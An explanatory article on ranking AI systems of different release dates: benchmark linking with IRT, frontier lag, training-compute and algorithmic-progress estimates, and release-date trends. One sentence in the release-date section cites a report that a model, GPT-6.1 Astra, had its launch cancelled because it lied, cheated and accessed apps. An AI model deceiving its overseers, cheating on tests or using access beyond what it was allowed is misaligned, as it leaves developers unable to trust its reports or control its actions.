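# Placing AI systems of different release dates on one capability scale

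## Why systems released at different times are hard to rank

A capability scale rates AI systems with numbers that can be compared even when the systems took different tests or were released at different times. A higher number means a more capable system. Most of the systems are large language models, which learn from very large bodies of text and then answer questions, write code and work through problems. Forecasters use these scales to estimate how fast the field is advancing. Governments and companies use them to judge how far one developer trails another, and often express the gap in time, such as seven months.

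A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that gives each system a score between 0% and 100%. Ranking systems directly by score requires testing them all on the same benchmark, and that benchmark must be able to separate their scores. In practice, no benchmark stays useful long enough for that, and older systems are often no longer available to test on a new one.

### Saturated benchmarks and withdrawn systems

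A benchmark separates systems only within a certain range of ability, because systems below that range all fail and systems above it all pass. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) gives an example of each. GPT and GPT-2, two early OpenAI systems, would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is substantially more capable. The much later o1 and o3 would both come close to full marks on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. A benchmark is called saturated when leading systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects benchmark results, puts the usual time to saturation at one to three years.

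The number of benchmarks that count as saturated depends a good deal on how saturation is measured. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) took the five best scores on each of 60 text benchmarks. They divided the gap between the first and fifth scores by the statistical error they expected in that gap to get a ratio, R. They then computed an index, exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the leaders become indistinguishable. The index was 0.7 or more on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, a level they class as high or very high saturation.

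That count of "about half" is only approximate. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, the error formula uses the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. For a benchmark of 10,000 questions on which the best system scores 95% and the fifth 94%, the index is 0.91 with the square root and practically zero without it. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the full number, the ranking of the benchmarks stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same saturation class. The index is also high when the top systems cluster at a low score, which they call stagnation.

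Many old systems can no longer be compared with newer ones on the new, harder tests because they are no longer available to run. Most leading systems run only on computers that their developers control, and the developers switch them off to make room for successors. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, requests to a retired system fail. The company withdrew Claude 3.5 Sonnet from its own service on 28 October 2025 and Claude 3 Opus, released in early 2024, on 5 January 2026. It lists the loss of access for comparative studies among the downsides of retiring systems. OpenAI has scheduled GPT-5 and o3 for removal from its standard programming interface on 11 December 2026. Systems with open weights, whose trained parameters anyone may download, can still be run after their developers retire them. But even when an old system still runs, it may score near zero on a hard new test.

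Two systems released a couple of years apart may have no informative test in common. In a table that Epoch AI publishes for three mathematics benchmarks, Meta's Llama 2-7B (July 2023) has a single score, 17% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) has 91% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems, and 27% on FrontierMath, but no GSM8K score. These three scores alone don't show how far apart the two systems are. However, a few systems in the table have scores on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME, and these can link the results on one test to those on the other. GPT-4 scored 92% and 1%, and GPT-4o mini scored 91% and 7%.

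### Latent capability and the logistic model

To use the bridge, researchers assume that each system has one underlying level of ability, its latent capability. Nobody observes this number. Researchers estimate it from the system's pattern of test results, with methods from item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that grew up in educational testing and that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of test items together. Ho and colleagues apply the idea to whole benchmarks:

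score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The difficulty of a benchmark is the capability at which the formula predicts a score of 50%. The slope determines how sharply the predicted score rises with capability. It is steep when the tasks are all about equally hard, because a small gain in capability takes a system from failing most of them to passing most of them. Mixing easy and hard tasks makes the slope shallow.

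The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which converts log-odds into a score. Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so a score of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, 73% means about 2.7 to 1, and 88% means about 7.4 to 1. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, which for these three scores gives 0, 1 and 2. Scores below 50% mirror those above it, so 27% has log-odds of −1 and 12% has −2. The formula therefore sets the log-odds of a system's score equal to the slope times the difference between capability and difficulty.

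With a slope of 1, each extra unit of capability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, whatever the system's starting level. The gain in percentage points is smaller near 0% and 100%. One unit raises a score of 50% to 73%, but a score of 95% only to 98%. The difference between two raw scores is therefore a poor guide to the difference in capability between two systems.

The formula ignores limits on the scores a test can produce. A four-option multiple-choice test has a floor of about 25% from guessing, and errors in the answer key can hold the best possible score below 100%. More seriously, the formula puts all systems in a single order. As *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) explains for the question-level version, a system with higher capability gets a higher predicted chance of success on every item. The formula therefore cannot represent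 one system being better at code and another being better at images. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully describe a system, but use one for simplicity.

### Linking: comparing systems that share no test

Linking uses systems that took both of two tests to place the tests, and every system that took either one, on a single scale. Suppose an easy benchmark E has difficulty 0, a hard benchmark H has unknown difficulty, and both have a slope of 1. The log-odds of a score then equal capability minus difficulty, so each step of the linking calculation is an addition or a subtraction.

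System A scores 50% on E, which gives log-odds of 0, so its capability is 0. System B scores 88% on E, which gives log-odds of 2, so its capability is 2. B also scores 27% on H, which gives log-odds of −1, so H's difficulty is one unit above B's capability, at 3. System C scores 73% on H, which gives log-odds of 1, so its capability is one unit above H's difficulty, at 4.

| System | Score on E (difficulty 0) | Score on H (difficulty 3) | Capability |
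|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not taken; predicted 5% | 0 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| C | not taken; predicted 98% | 73% | 4 |

A and C are now four units apart on one scale, although they never took the same test. Giving both systems E or H would not have helped much, because C's predicted score on E is near the maximum and A's predicted score on H is near zero.

This comparison depends on B's scores on both E and H. If B had scored 20% on H, the estimated difficulty of H would be 3.4 and the estimated capability of C would be 4.4, even though C's own result was unchanged. If B's developer trained it on questions that resemble those in E, B's inflated score on E would also make H look harder than it is and C more capable. Differences in test conditions can cause similar errors. Epoch AI's table lists Claude Opus 4.1 at 40% on OTIS Mock AIME in one setting and at 69% with an allowance of 27,000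 tokens (word fragments) for reasoning, a difference of 1.2 in log-odds. A bridging system therefore has to be the same system, tested in comparable conditions, on both benchmarks.

The estimate of C's capability also depends on the slope of H, which the example assumed. If the slope were 2, B would be half a unit below H's difficulty and C half a unit above, so C's capability would be 3. With B as the only bridge, the scores fit either slope equally well. A second bridging system with a different capability would determine the slope, since two points fix both the position and the steepness of H's curve. Real bridges tend to be less reliable than B. GPT-4's score of 1% on OTIS Mock AIME is at the flat end of the curve, where a change from 1% to 2% moves the log-odds by 0.7. Near the middle, a change from 50% to 51% moves them by 0.04.

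Exam boards usually handle this problem by linking two tests through anchors, a smaller set of questions common to both. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) describes a rule that fits the link to all the anchors together and gives more weight to those with more responses, so that no single question has to keep exactly the same difficulty. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out that AI systems, unlike human candidates, do not tire, so every system can answer every question and the whole population can act as the anchor. That works only for systems that are still available. For the incomplete historical record, Ho and colleagues estimate all capabilities, difficulties and slopes in one fit, so the link depends on many bridging systems instead of B alone. This method still needs enough systems that took more than one benchmark.

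### What the numbers mean

The values 0, 2 and 4 are partly a matter of convention. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves each predicted score the same, because the formula uses only the differences between them. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the scores unchanged. Researchers therefore have to choose the scale's zero and unit, which the data don't determine. Ho and colleagues give WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, as the example did with E. GPT-5 has a capability of about 2.65 on their scale and 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the same formula with a different zero and unit. "Twice as capable" therefore has no meaning on either scale, but one distance can still be compared with another. Ho and colleagues suggest counting in jumps from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and OpenAI's o1-mini is about half a jump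 above GPT-4 for any choice of zero and unit.

Readers can take such a scale to support claims about order, distances or dates. The claim about order is the most modest. In the example, C still ranks above B, and B above A, even if the slope of H is 2.

The distances between systems depend on the choice of curve. With the logistic curve, C leads B by as much as B leads A. Replacing each capability with its exponential gives 1, 7.4 and 54.6. If the curve is redrawn to match, every predicted score stays the same, but C's lead over B becomes about seven times B's lead over A. Both versions fit the test scores equally well, so a reason to prefer one spacing has to come from outside the scores, for instance from a unit with its own meaning, such as the human working time in METR's time horizon.

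### The frontier, and two ways to measure a gap

Release dates enter the comparison through the frontier, which is the highest capability, on a stated measure, of any system released up to a given date. The frontier rises when a new system exceeds it and never falls. Suppose system A, with a capability of 0, came out in January 2023, B, with a capability of 2, in January 2024, and C, with a capability of 4, in January 2025. The frontier is then 0 throughout 2023 and 2 throughout 2024, and it rises to 4 when C is released.

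Suppose another developer releases system D, with a capability of 1, in July 2024. The vertical gap is the difference in capability between D and the frontier on the same date, which here is one unit. The horizontal gap is the time between the frontier reaching D's capability and D's release. The frontier first reached that level in January 2024, when B came out, so D lags by six months.

A straight line drawn from A to B gives a different lag from the same data. It reaches a capability of 1 in July 2023, which puts D twelve months behind. The staircase uses only the systems' order and release dates, while the line also uses the distances between them on the capability scale. When a system is ahead of everything before it, the staircase has no earlier date to match it to, so estimating how many months ahead it is requires extending a trend line beyond the record.

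Epoch AI has measured both gaps between open-weight systems and the frontier. In October 2025 it found an average horizontal gap, or time lag, of 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) and a vertical gap of 7 points on its index (0 to 14). For January to May 2026 it found gaps of four months and 8 points. A lag of four months looks short, because 8 points is about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The lag is short partly because Epoch AI counts an open-weight system as level with an earlier leader if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data, an allowance that the vertical gap doesn't include. If the open-weight system's own estimate has to be strictly higher, the average lag grows to six months.

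The lag also depends on the choice of measure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that on a cybersecurity index, the best open-weight system of October 2026, GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed systems had reached six to seven months earlier. Such comparisons also leave out any systems developers have not released, and Epoch AI warns that its estimates may therefore understate the true gap.

A lag in months measures how long ago the leading systems were as capable as the followers are now. *How far behind are open models?* distinguishes this from how long open systems will take to match today's best closed ones. Only the first can be calculated from existing scores. The two will be equal if the followers cover the same stretch of the scale as quickly as the leaders did, but a six-month lag is not evidence that they will.

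## Ranking by training compute: the Llama families, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Researchers can rank AI systems by training compute without testing them. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. For a language model, it is approximately 6 × parameters × training tokens. Meta trained Llama-2-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters, on about 2 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. Training compute has no maximum, unlike a benchmark score, and it stays the same after the developer retires the model.

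Training compute ranks models well when they share a training recipe, meaning the same algorithms and data. Developers often release a family of such models in several sizes, and within a family, models trained with more compute are reliably more capable. Compute is a less reliable guide when models come from different recipes or years.

### The compute relation and its Llama estimates

Ho and colleagues write the relation between compute and capability as

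C = k ln F + b

where C is a model's capability on their benchmark-based scale, F is its training compute and ln is the natural logarithm. Multiplying the compute by a given factor always adds the same amount of capability, and k sets how much. The term b is what they call algorithmic quality. It covers everything that makes a model better without more compute in its final training run, including better data.

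Newer models tend to have both more compute and better recipes, so estimating k from all models together would attribute gains from better recipes to compute. Ho and colleagues therefore estimate k within model families, where the recipe stays fixed. They had enough scores for three families, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each. The values of k were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, averaging 0.168. At that average, ten times the compute adds 0.39 units of capability. GPT-5 is 1.05 units above GPT-4, so achieving that gain with an unchanged recipe would take roughly 500 times GPT-4's compute.

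Given k, they subtract k ln F from each model's capability to get its b. Among frontier models, excluding distilled ones (small models trained on the output of larger ones), b rose by 0.297 a year. Gaining 0.297 units from compute alone would require multiplying F by exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold each year.

The figure of 6 is very uncertain. Using each family's own k gives 5 times a year for LLaMA, 4 for LLaMA 2 and 20 for LLaMA 3.1, and the 95% intervals together run from 1 to 50. When k is small, added compute contributes little, so more of the observed gains must come from the recipe. Ho and colleagues can't explain why k is so low for LLaMA 3.1, and they are suspicious of the estimate but found no strong reason to exclude it. When they fit k to all models at once, it rises to 0.22 and the yearly factor drops to 2.7.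 Both changes are in the direction one would expect if the recipe's gains were attributed to compute.

### Equal compute, two years apart

If two developers train models with the same compute two years apart, a ranking by compute places the models level, but the newer one is ahead by 2 × 0.297 = 0.594 units of capability, since the term k ln F cancels. The older recipe would have needed exp(0.594/0.168), or about 34 times, as much compute to reach the same capability.

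If the older model has ten times the compute of the newer one, it gains 0.39 units but is still 0.2 behind, even though it ranks first by compute. It comes out ahead only if it has more than 34 times the newer model's compute. This threshold depends on k, which is uncertain. It is about 16 with the yearly factor from LLaMA 2 and about 400 with the one from LLaMA 3.1.

### Expressing capability as equivalent compute

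Test results can also be used to estimate training compute. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the benchmark scores of 77 base models, which had not yet been tuned to follow instructions, from 21 families. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most across the models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. The first component is close to a weighted average of all the benchmarks and accounts for nearly 80% of the variation. The first three together account for about 97%.

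In model families with a controlled training recipe and known compute, the first component rises almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, which accounts for more than 90% of the component's variation within each family. The lines differ in height and slope from family to family. Ruan and colleagues fit a separate slope for each family, while Ho and colleagues use a single slope, k, for all of them.

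To put all the models in one unit, Ruan and colleagues choose a reference family, Llama 2. For a given target task they combine the three components into a single score, P, that predicts success on the task. They then fit the line P = w ln F + b to the Llama 2 models and solve it for compute:

equivalent compute = exp((P − b) / w)

The result is the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match the other model. If another developer's model has the P that the Llama 2 line reaches at 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, its Llama-2-equivalent compute is 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, even if the developer used a third as much. The conversion needs only test scores, so it also works for systems such as GPT-4 whose real compute is secret. It doesn't change the order of the models by P, but the ratios between their equivalent compute depend on the reference family, because a steeper line turns the same difference in P into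 a smaller multiple of compute.

"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" tested its method by fitting it to 47 models with no more compute than Llama-2-7B and predicting the results of 30 larger ones. On tasks where success seems to appear suddenly with scale, its predictions had much smaller errors than predictions from raw compute. The paper also made forecasts in May 2024, which extrapolated well when checked that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1-405B. These tests relied on a table of scores with less than 1% missing, and no such table exists for the longer historical record.

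Later work has also separated the effects of release date and developer. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) fits a regression to the scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge and reasoning test. It models the log-odds of each score as the sum of terms for log compute, release period and developer, plus a remainder for the individual model. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds.

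Compute explains only 32% of the differences in performance among all 809 models, and 45% among those of ten major developers. Much of the rest is specific to individual models. Even after allowing for period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency matches one at the 10th percentile trained with 41 times as much compute. That gap is about 1.3 in log-odds, the difference between scores of 50% and 78%.

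Compute looks much more important for the best models. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the best model's performance to scale in their first period and 88% in their last, when the best model used almost 5,000 times as much training compute. But the best model in the last period was GPT-4.5, and their data end five months before OpenAI released GPT-5, which is better and probably took less compute to train.

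### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Ho and colleagues give GPT-4.5 a capability score of 2.09 and GPT-5, in its high reasoning setting, 2.65. The gap of 0.56 is about what the frontier gains in a year on their scale. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-4.5 very likely used more training compute. This is an outside judgement, and the exact figures are uncertain, but if it is right, ranking the two models by training compute wrongly places GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

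The relation C = k ln F + b gives a rough idea of how far wrong the compute ranking is. At the average k, scaling up GPT-4.5's recipe to close the 0.56-unit gap with GPT-5 would have taken about 28 times its compute. The k values for LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 give a range of 16 to 106 times. These estimates extrapolate from Meta's models to OpenAI's and don't account for the extra reasoning GPT-5 does when it answers.

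Judged by compute alone, GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 at least as much as expected. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, drew a scaling trend through eight Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and used it to predict the gain from GPT-4.5's tenfold increase in pre-training compute over GPT-4. GPT-4.5 was on the trend or above it. Ho and colleagues' scores are consistent with this. They place GPT-4.5 0.49 units above GPT-4, and a tenfold increase in compute explains 0.39 units of that gain. That leaves only 0.1 units for two years of better recipes, although frontier models gained about 0.3 units a year from such improvements.

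GPT-5's advantage came largely from using compute differently. Developers first pre-train a model to predict text, then post-train it, for instance with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers to problems it attempts. According to Epoch AI, most language models until recently used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make post-training for reasoning work at a larger scale, and Epoch AI estimates that this cut the pre-training needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training can get the same performance by spending $20 million and $2 million. The tenfold estimate is based on limited data and varies with the benchmark.

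OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as big as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks this would have needed more experiments, data and time than competition from other developers allowed, so OpenAI pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model.

GPT-5 was not the only exception. The compute used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, but most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than that but did not clearly beat its competitors' best models. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

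### What the operation count leaves out

The usual figure for training compute covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included, because OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Ranking by total development compute might therefore correctly place GPT-5 above GPT-4.5, but nobody outside OpenAI can estimate those totals with any precision.

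Distillation leaves a similar gap in counts of training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of the capability of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. DistilBERT's count leaves out the compute used to train BERT, even though DistilBERT couldn't exist without it. Training on synthetic data from a larger model has the same effect. Developers often don't say whether they used either method, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI may have distilled o3 partly from GPT-4.5. Ho and colleagues got almost the same rate of progress, a factor of 5 a year, when they put the known distilled models back into their data. Leaving out the larger model's compute matters much more when placing an individual small model.

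Reinforcement learning distorted the ranking in 2024 and 2025 because it added a lot of capability for a small share of total compute. This may not last. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected that post-training would soon be so large that tripling it would take about as much compute as tripling the whole training budget. Developers would then have to raise total compute again to get further gains from scaling post-training.

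A system can also use compute after training, by reasoning at length before it answers. The amount of reasoning may change its score a great deal, but its training compute stays the same. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B beats the company's earlier Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute, but it costs more to run because its price per token is similar and it generates many more tokens. The higher running cost offsets part of the apparent saving in training.

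Finally, ranking by compute requires figures that the developers of leading closed systems, including those of 2026, mostly keep secret. The formula 6 × parameters × tokens can't be used when both numbers are confidential. Missing figures can also make a dataset misleading about the systems it does include. OpenAI's o1 was probably the first model to reach the level of xAI's Grok 3, and may have used less compute, but a dataset without a good estimate for o1 can wrongly show Grok 3 as the first.

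### Why estimates of algorithmic progress disagree

Comparing the training compute of systems from different years requires a correction for algorithmic progress, and published estimates of its rate differ by more than a factor of ten. The standard reference is *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others (2024), which covers 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). This is a factor of about 3 a year. The model assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time, which Parker Whitfill has argued could bias the result badly in either direction. He later published an estimate with Ben Snodin and Joel Becker that also came to a factor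 of 3 a year.

Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a much higher figure. Scher set thresholds on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each threshold, he selected every model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to estimate how fast the required compute fell. The median across thresholds was a 16-fold reduction per year, and a mean weighted by his own judgement was 57-fold.

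| Estimate | What it measures | Fall in compute per year | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training compute for fixed performance, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× (after a data update) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly pre-training | 3× | 2–40× |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers | about 3.5× (7.5× over some 20 months) | none |
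| Ho and colleagues, k from Llama families | Models at the capability frontier | 6× | 1–50× |
| Ho and colleagues, single regression on compute and date | All models with compute estimates | 20× | 7–40× |
| Ho and colleagues, direct comparison | Cheapest models within a capability band | 10× | 2–400× |
| Scher | Cheapest models above a threshold | 16× or 57× | 2–200× (his overall view, centred on 20×) |
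| Epoch AI newsletter | Informed guess, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× |

Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher distinguishes catch-up progress from progress at the frontier. The catch-up rate describes how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls once a system has reached it. The frontier rate describes how much algorithmic improvements raise the capability of the best systems at a given amount of compute. Followers have several advantages: they can distill the leading model or train on its output, they know the goal is attainable, and they may learn how the leader reached it. But Scher suggests that frontier progress could be faster if extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns there, because a better algorithm would then save an especially large amount of compute.

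The data of Mertens and colleagues show how much the choice of followers matters. A model first scored 15% on MMLU-Pro, adjusted for guessing, in January 2023. By the end of their data, the major developers could match that score with a fiftieth of the compute, and small developers with about an eight-thousandth. Averaged over the whole period, the compute required fell by a factor of roughly 6 a year for the major developers and more than 50 a year for the small ones.

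Catch-up estimates also depend heavily on which model happened to come first. Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the paper by Ho and colleagues, objected that Scher's result came mainly from Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers were widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of compute. Scher reran the analysis without them and got 44 instead of 57, with the median still at 16, and Shah withdrew the claim. His other objections are stronger. Scher's rates for individual thresholds range from 2 to 30,000 times a year, newer models may be better tuned to the benchmarks, and reasoning models shift compute from training to use. Shah still agreed that 3 was too low for catch-up. For the year to September 2026, he predicted a thirteenfold fall in the training compute needed to reach one high threshold, while Scher predicted a twentyfold fall.

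Algorithmic progress may not have a single rate. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most of the innovations saved less than half the compute each. The exception was the move from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to transformers, the type behind today's language models. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as transformers to reach a modest level of accuracy in predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. In Ho and colleagues' terms, the transformer raised k as well as b.

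If the compute that transformers save over LSTMs grows with scale, developers can appear to make algorithmic progress just by training larger transformers. Each bigger model looks more efficient when compared with an LSTM, even if its design is no more efficient than that of earlier transformers. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they can reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to transformers and to a better balance between model size and training data. They extrapolated from experiments below 10¹⁸ FLOP to models of about 10²³ FLOP, so the size of the effect at the frontier is uncertain.

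Comparisons across years depend heavily on the rate chosen. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year. Over two years, the low estimate makes using a newer recipe equivalent to having 9 times as much compute, and the high estimate makes it equivalent to having 3,600 times as much.

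## Ranking by release date: what the date records and what it misses

Developers of closed systems usually keep training compute secret, but release dates are public, so forecasters can use them to include these systems on a capability scale. Newer systems tend to have more training compute, better algorithms and better data, so the date can stand in for all of these. The simplest method ranks systems from oldest to newest, but forecasters more often fit a trend of capability against date and use it to estimate what the best systems will be able to do by a given month.

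A later release date does not itself make a model more capable, since holding back a finished model for six months does not improve it. A capability trend by release date is reliable only while compute, algorithms and data keep improving at a steady pace, and it describes the frontier better than it describes individual systems.

### Forecasting benchmark scores from dates

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared release date with training compute as the input to a forecast. Their one-step forecasts fit an S-shaped curve from the input directly to the score on a benchmark:

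score = σ(a × input + b)

The input is either the release date or the logarithm of training compute. Their two-step forecasts go through a general measure of capability, with a straight line for the first step and an S-shaped curve for the second:

capability = c × input + d

score = σ(e × capability + f)

They tried two measures of capability. One is PC-1, the first principal component of the benchmark scores, as in Ruan and colleagues' work. The other is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' responses. Elo ratings don't saturate, but a rating is meaningful only relative to the other models in the pool.

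Pimpale and colleagues fit the straight line only to frontier models because they wanted to forecast the best performance available at a given time. They fit the second-step curve to all models because they expected models with the same capability to get the same score, whether or not they had set a record.

They tested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks from a public leaderboard. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, then predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. The table gives the typical error (root-mean-square) for frontier models, in percentage points.

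| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date gave the best forecasts only when combined with a measure of capability. The test was small, with few frontier models and some test periods as short as two months, so it provides little evidence about longer-term forecasts.

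In a separate test, Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores of all the models, including those behind the frontier. Release date was the worst predictor, with an error of 14.6 points, compared with 10.2 for compute, 8.0 for Elo and 6.8 for PC-1. Factor studies have measured how much of the variation in benchmark scores is tied to date, but a model's release date can't show how far it is below the frontier.

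### The SWE-bench Verified forecast

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software. They predicted Elo from release date and then score from Elo, because Elo ratings were available for almost all public frontier models. They ran 17 models in a simple scaffold, a program that gives a model tools such as a command line and a file editor. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in this scaffold, while the best public scaffold known to use the same model reached 62.2%.

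Because the scaffold made so much difference, they published two forecasts for January 2026, 54% with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best available methods. They expected scores with the best methods to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027.

A commenter in *claude mythos system card preview*, a LessWrong discussion, cited two scores that allow a rough check of the forecast. Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic on 5 February 2026, scored 80.8%, about six points below the January forecast. Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, scored 93.9%, so a model passed 90% at about the predicted time. Pimpale and colleagues had thought their forecast might be too low because it didn't account for models that use more computation when they answer.

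By then, the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also audited 138 of the 500 problems, ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is at least 82 faulty problems, so any score above about 84% must include passes on some of them. A model can pass such a test by happening to write the solution the test expects, or by having seen that solution in training. The forecast was fairly close to the published scores, but scores in this range are weak evidence that it predicted the trend in coding ability correctly.

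### Several dates for one system

Whether the 90% forecast came true on time also depends on what counts as a release. Pimpale and colleagues date a model from its official release for public use, but Anthropic never made Mythos Preview generally available. The LessWrong commenter wrote that it was "sort of released today, if you count the system card". METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, instead dates each model from the developer's first public announcement (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*). For Mythos Preview, that was 7 April.

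Anthropic's staff had access to an early version of the model from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, according to the *System Card* (2026). Anthropic then gave access to selected organisations that maintain important software, for defensive cybersecurity only. The public had to wait until June for a related model, Claude Fable 5. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 is a restricted, general-use version of Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview.

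The date training ended would be closer to the underlying research than the release date is, but outsiders rarely know it, and it can be hard to define. Anthropic takes snapshots of a model during training, and most results in the Mythos Preview system card come from the final snapshot, not the early version that staff first used.

Some models never get a public release date. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that a developer may use a model internally before releasing it, or never release it. OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI cancelled the launch after internal safety tests and gave no new date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*. A chart of released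 systems omits GPT-6.1 Astra regardless of its capability.

Open-weight models have another date, the day the developer publishes the weights. The Chinese developer Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and let users send requests to copies running on servers the same day. It published the weights eleven days later, on 27 July. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) contrasts this gap with the 264 days between OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 and its publication of the largest version's weights. Dating GPT-2 by the publication of those weights instead of the announcement places it almost nine months later.

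Many users may be unable to run a model even after its weights are published. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, for Kimi K3. Commey therefore suggests recording four dates for each model: when it was announced, when hosted access began, when its weights were published, and when a particular group of users could run it.

Researchers sometimes have to plot one model's result at another model's release date. Kwa and colleagues wanted to include GPT-3, but OpenAI no longer offered it. They tested davinci-002, which OpenAI advertises as equivalent, and plotted its result at GPT-3's release date. They did the same for GPT-3.5 with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Using the substitutes' own dates would have placed an old level of capability too late on the chart. But if a substitute is better than the original, the early part of the trend is too high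 and progress since then looks slower than it was.

### How release delays bend a trend

If developers always waited equally long between finishing a model and releasing it, a trend by release date would have the right slope. The line would only be later than the trend by completion date, by the length of the delay. A changing delay alters the slope:

rate by release date = rate by completion date / (1 + g)

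Here g is the change in the delay divided by the time over which developers finish the models. Suppose the frontier gains 15 points a year by completion date, and over one year the delay rises steadily from two months to eight. The delay grows by six months in twelve, so g is 0.5. Models finished over 12 months come out over 18 months, so the rate measured by release date is 10 points a year.

If the delay instead falls from eight months to two, g is −0.5, the same models come out within six months, and the measured rate is 30 points a year. Going by release dates alone, progress would appear to slow in the first case and to double in speed in the second, although research moved at the same pace in both. Once the delay stops changing, the measured rate returns to 15 points a year.

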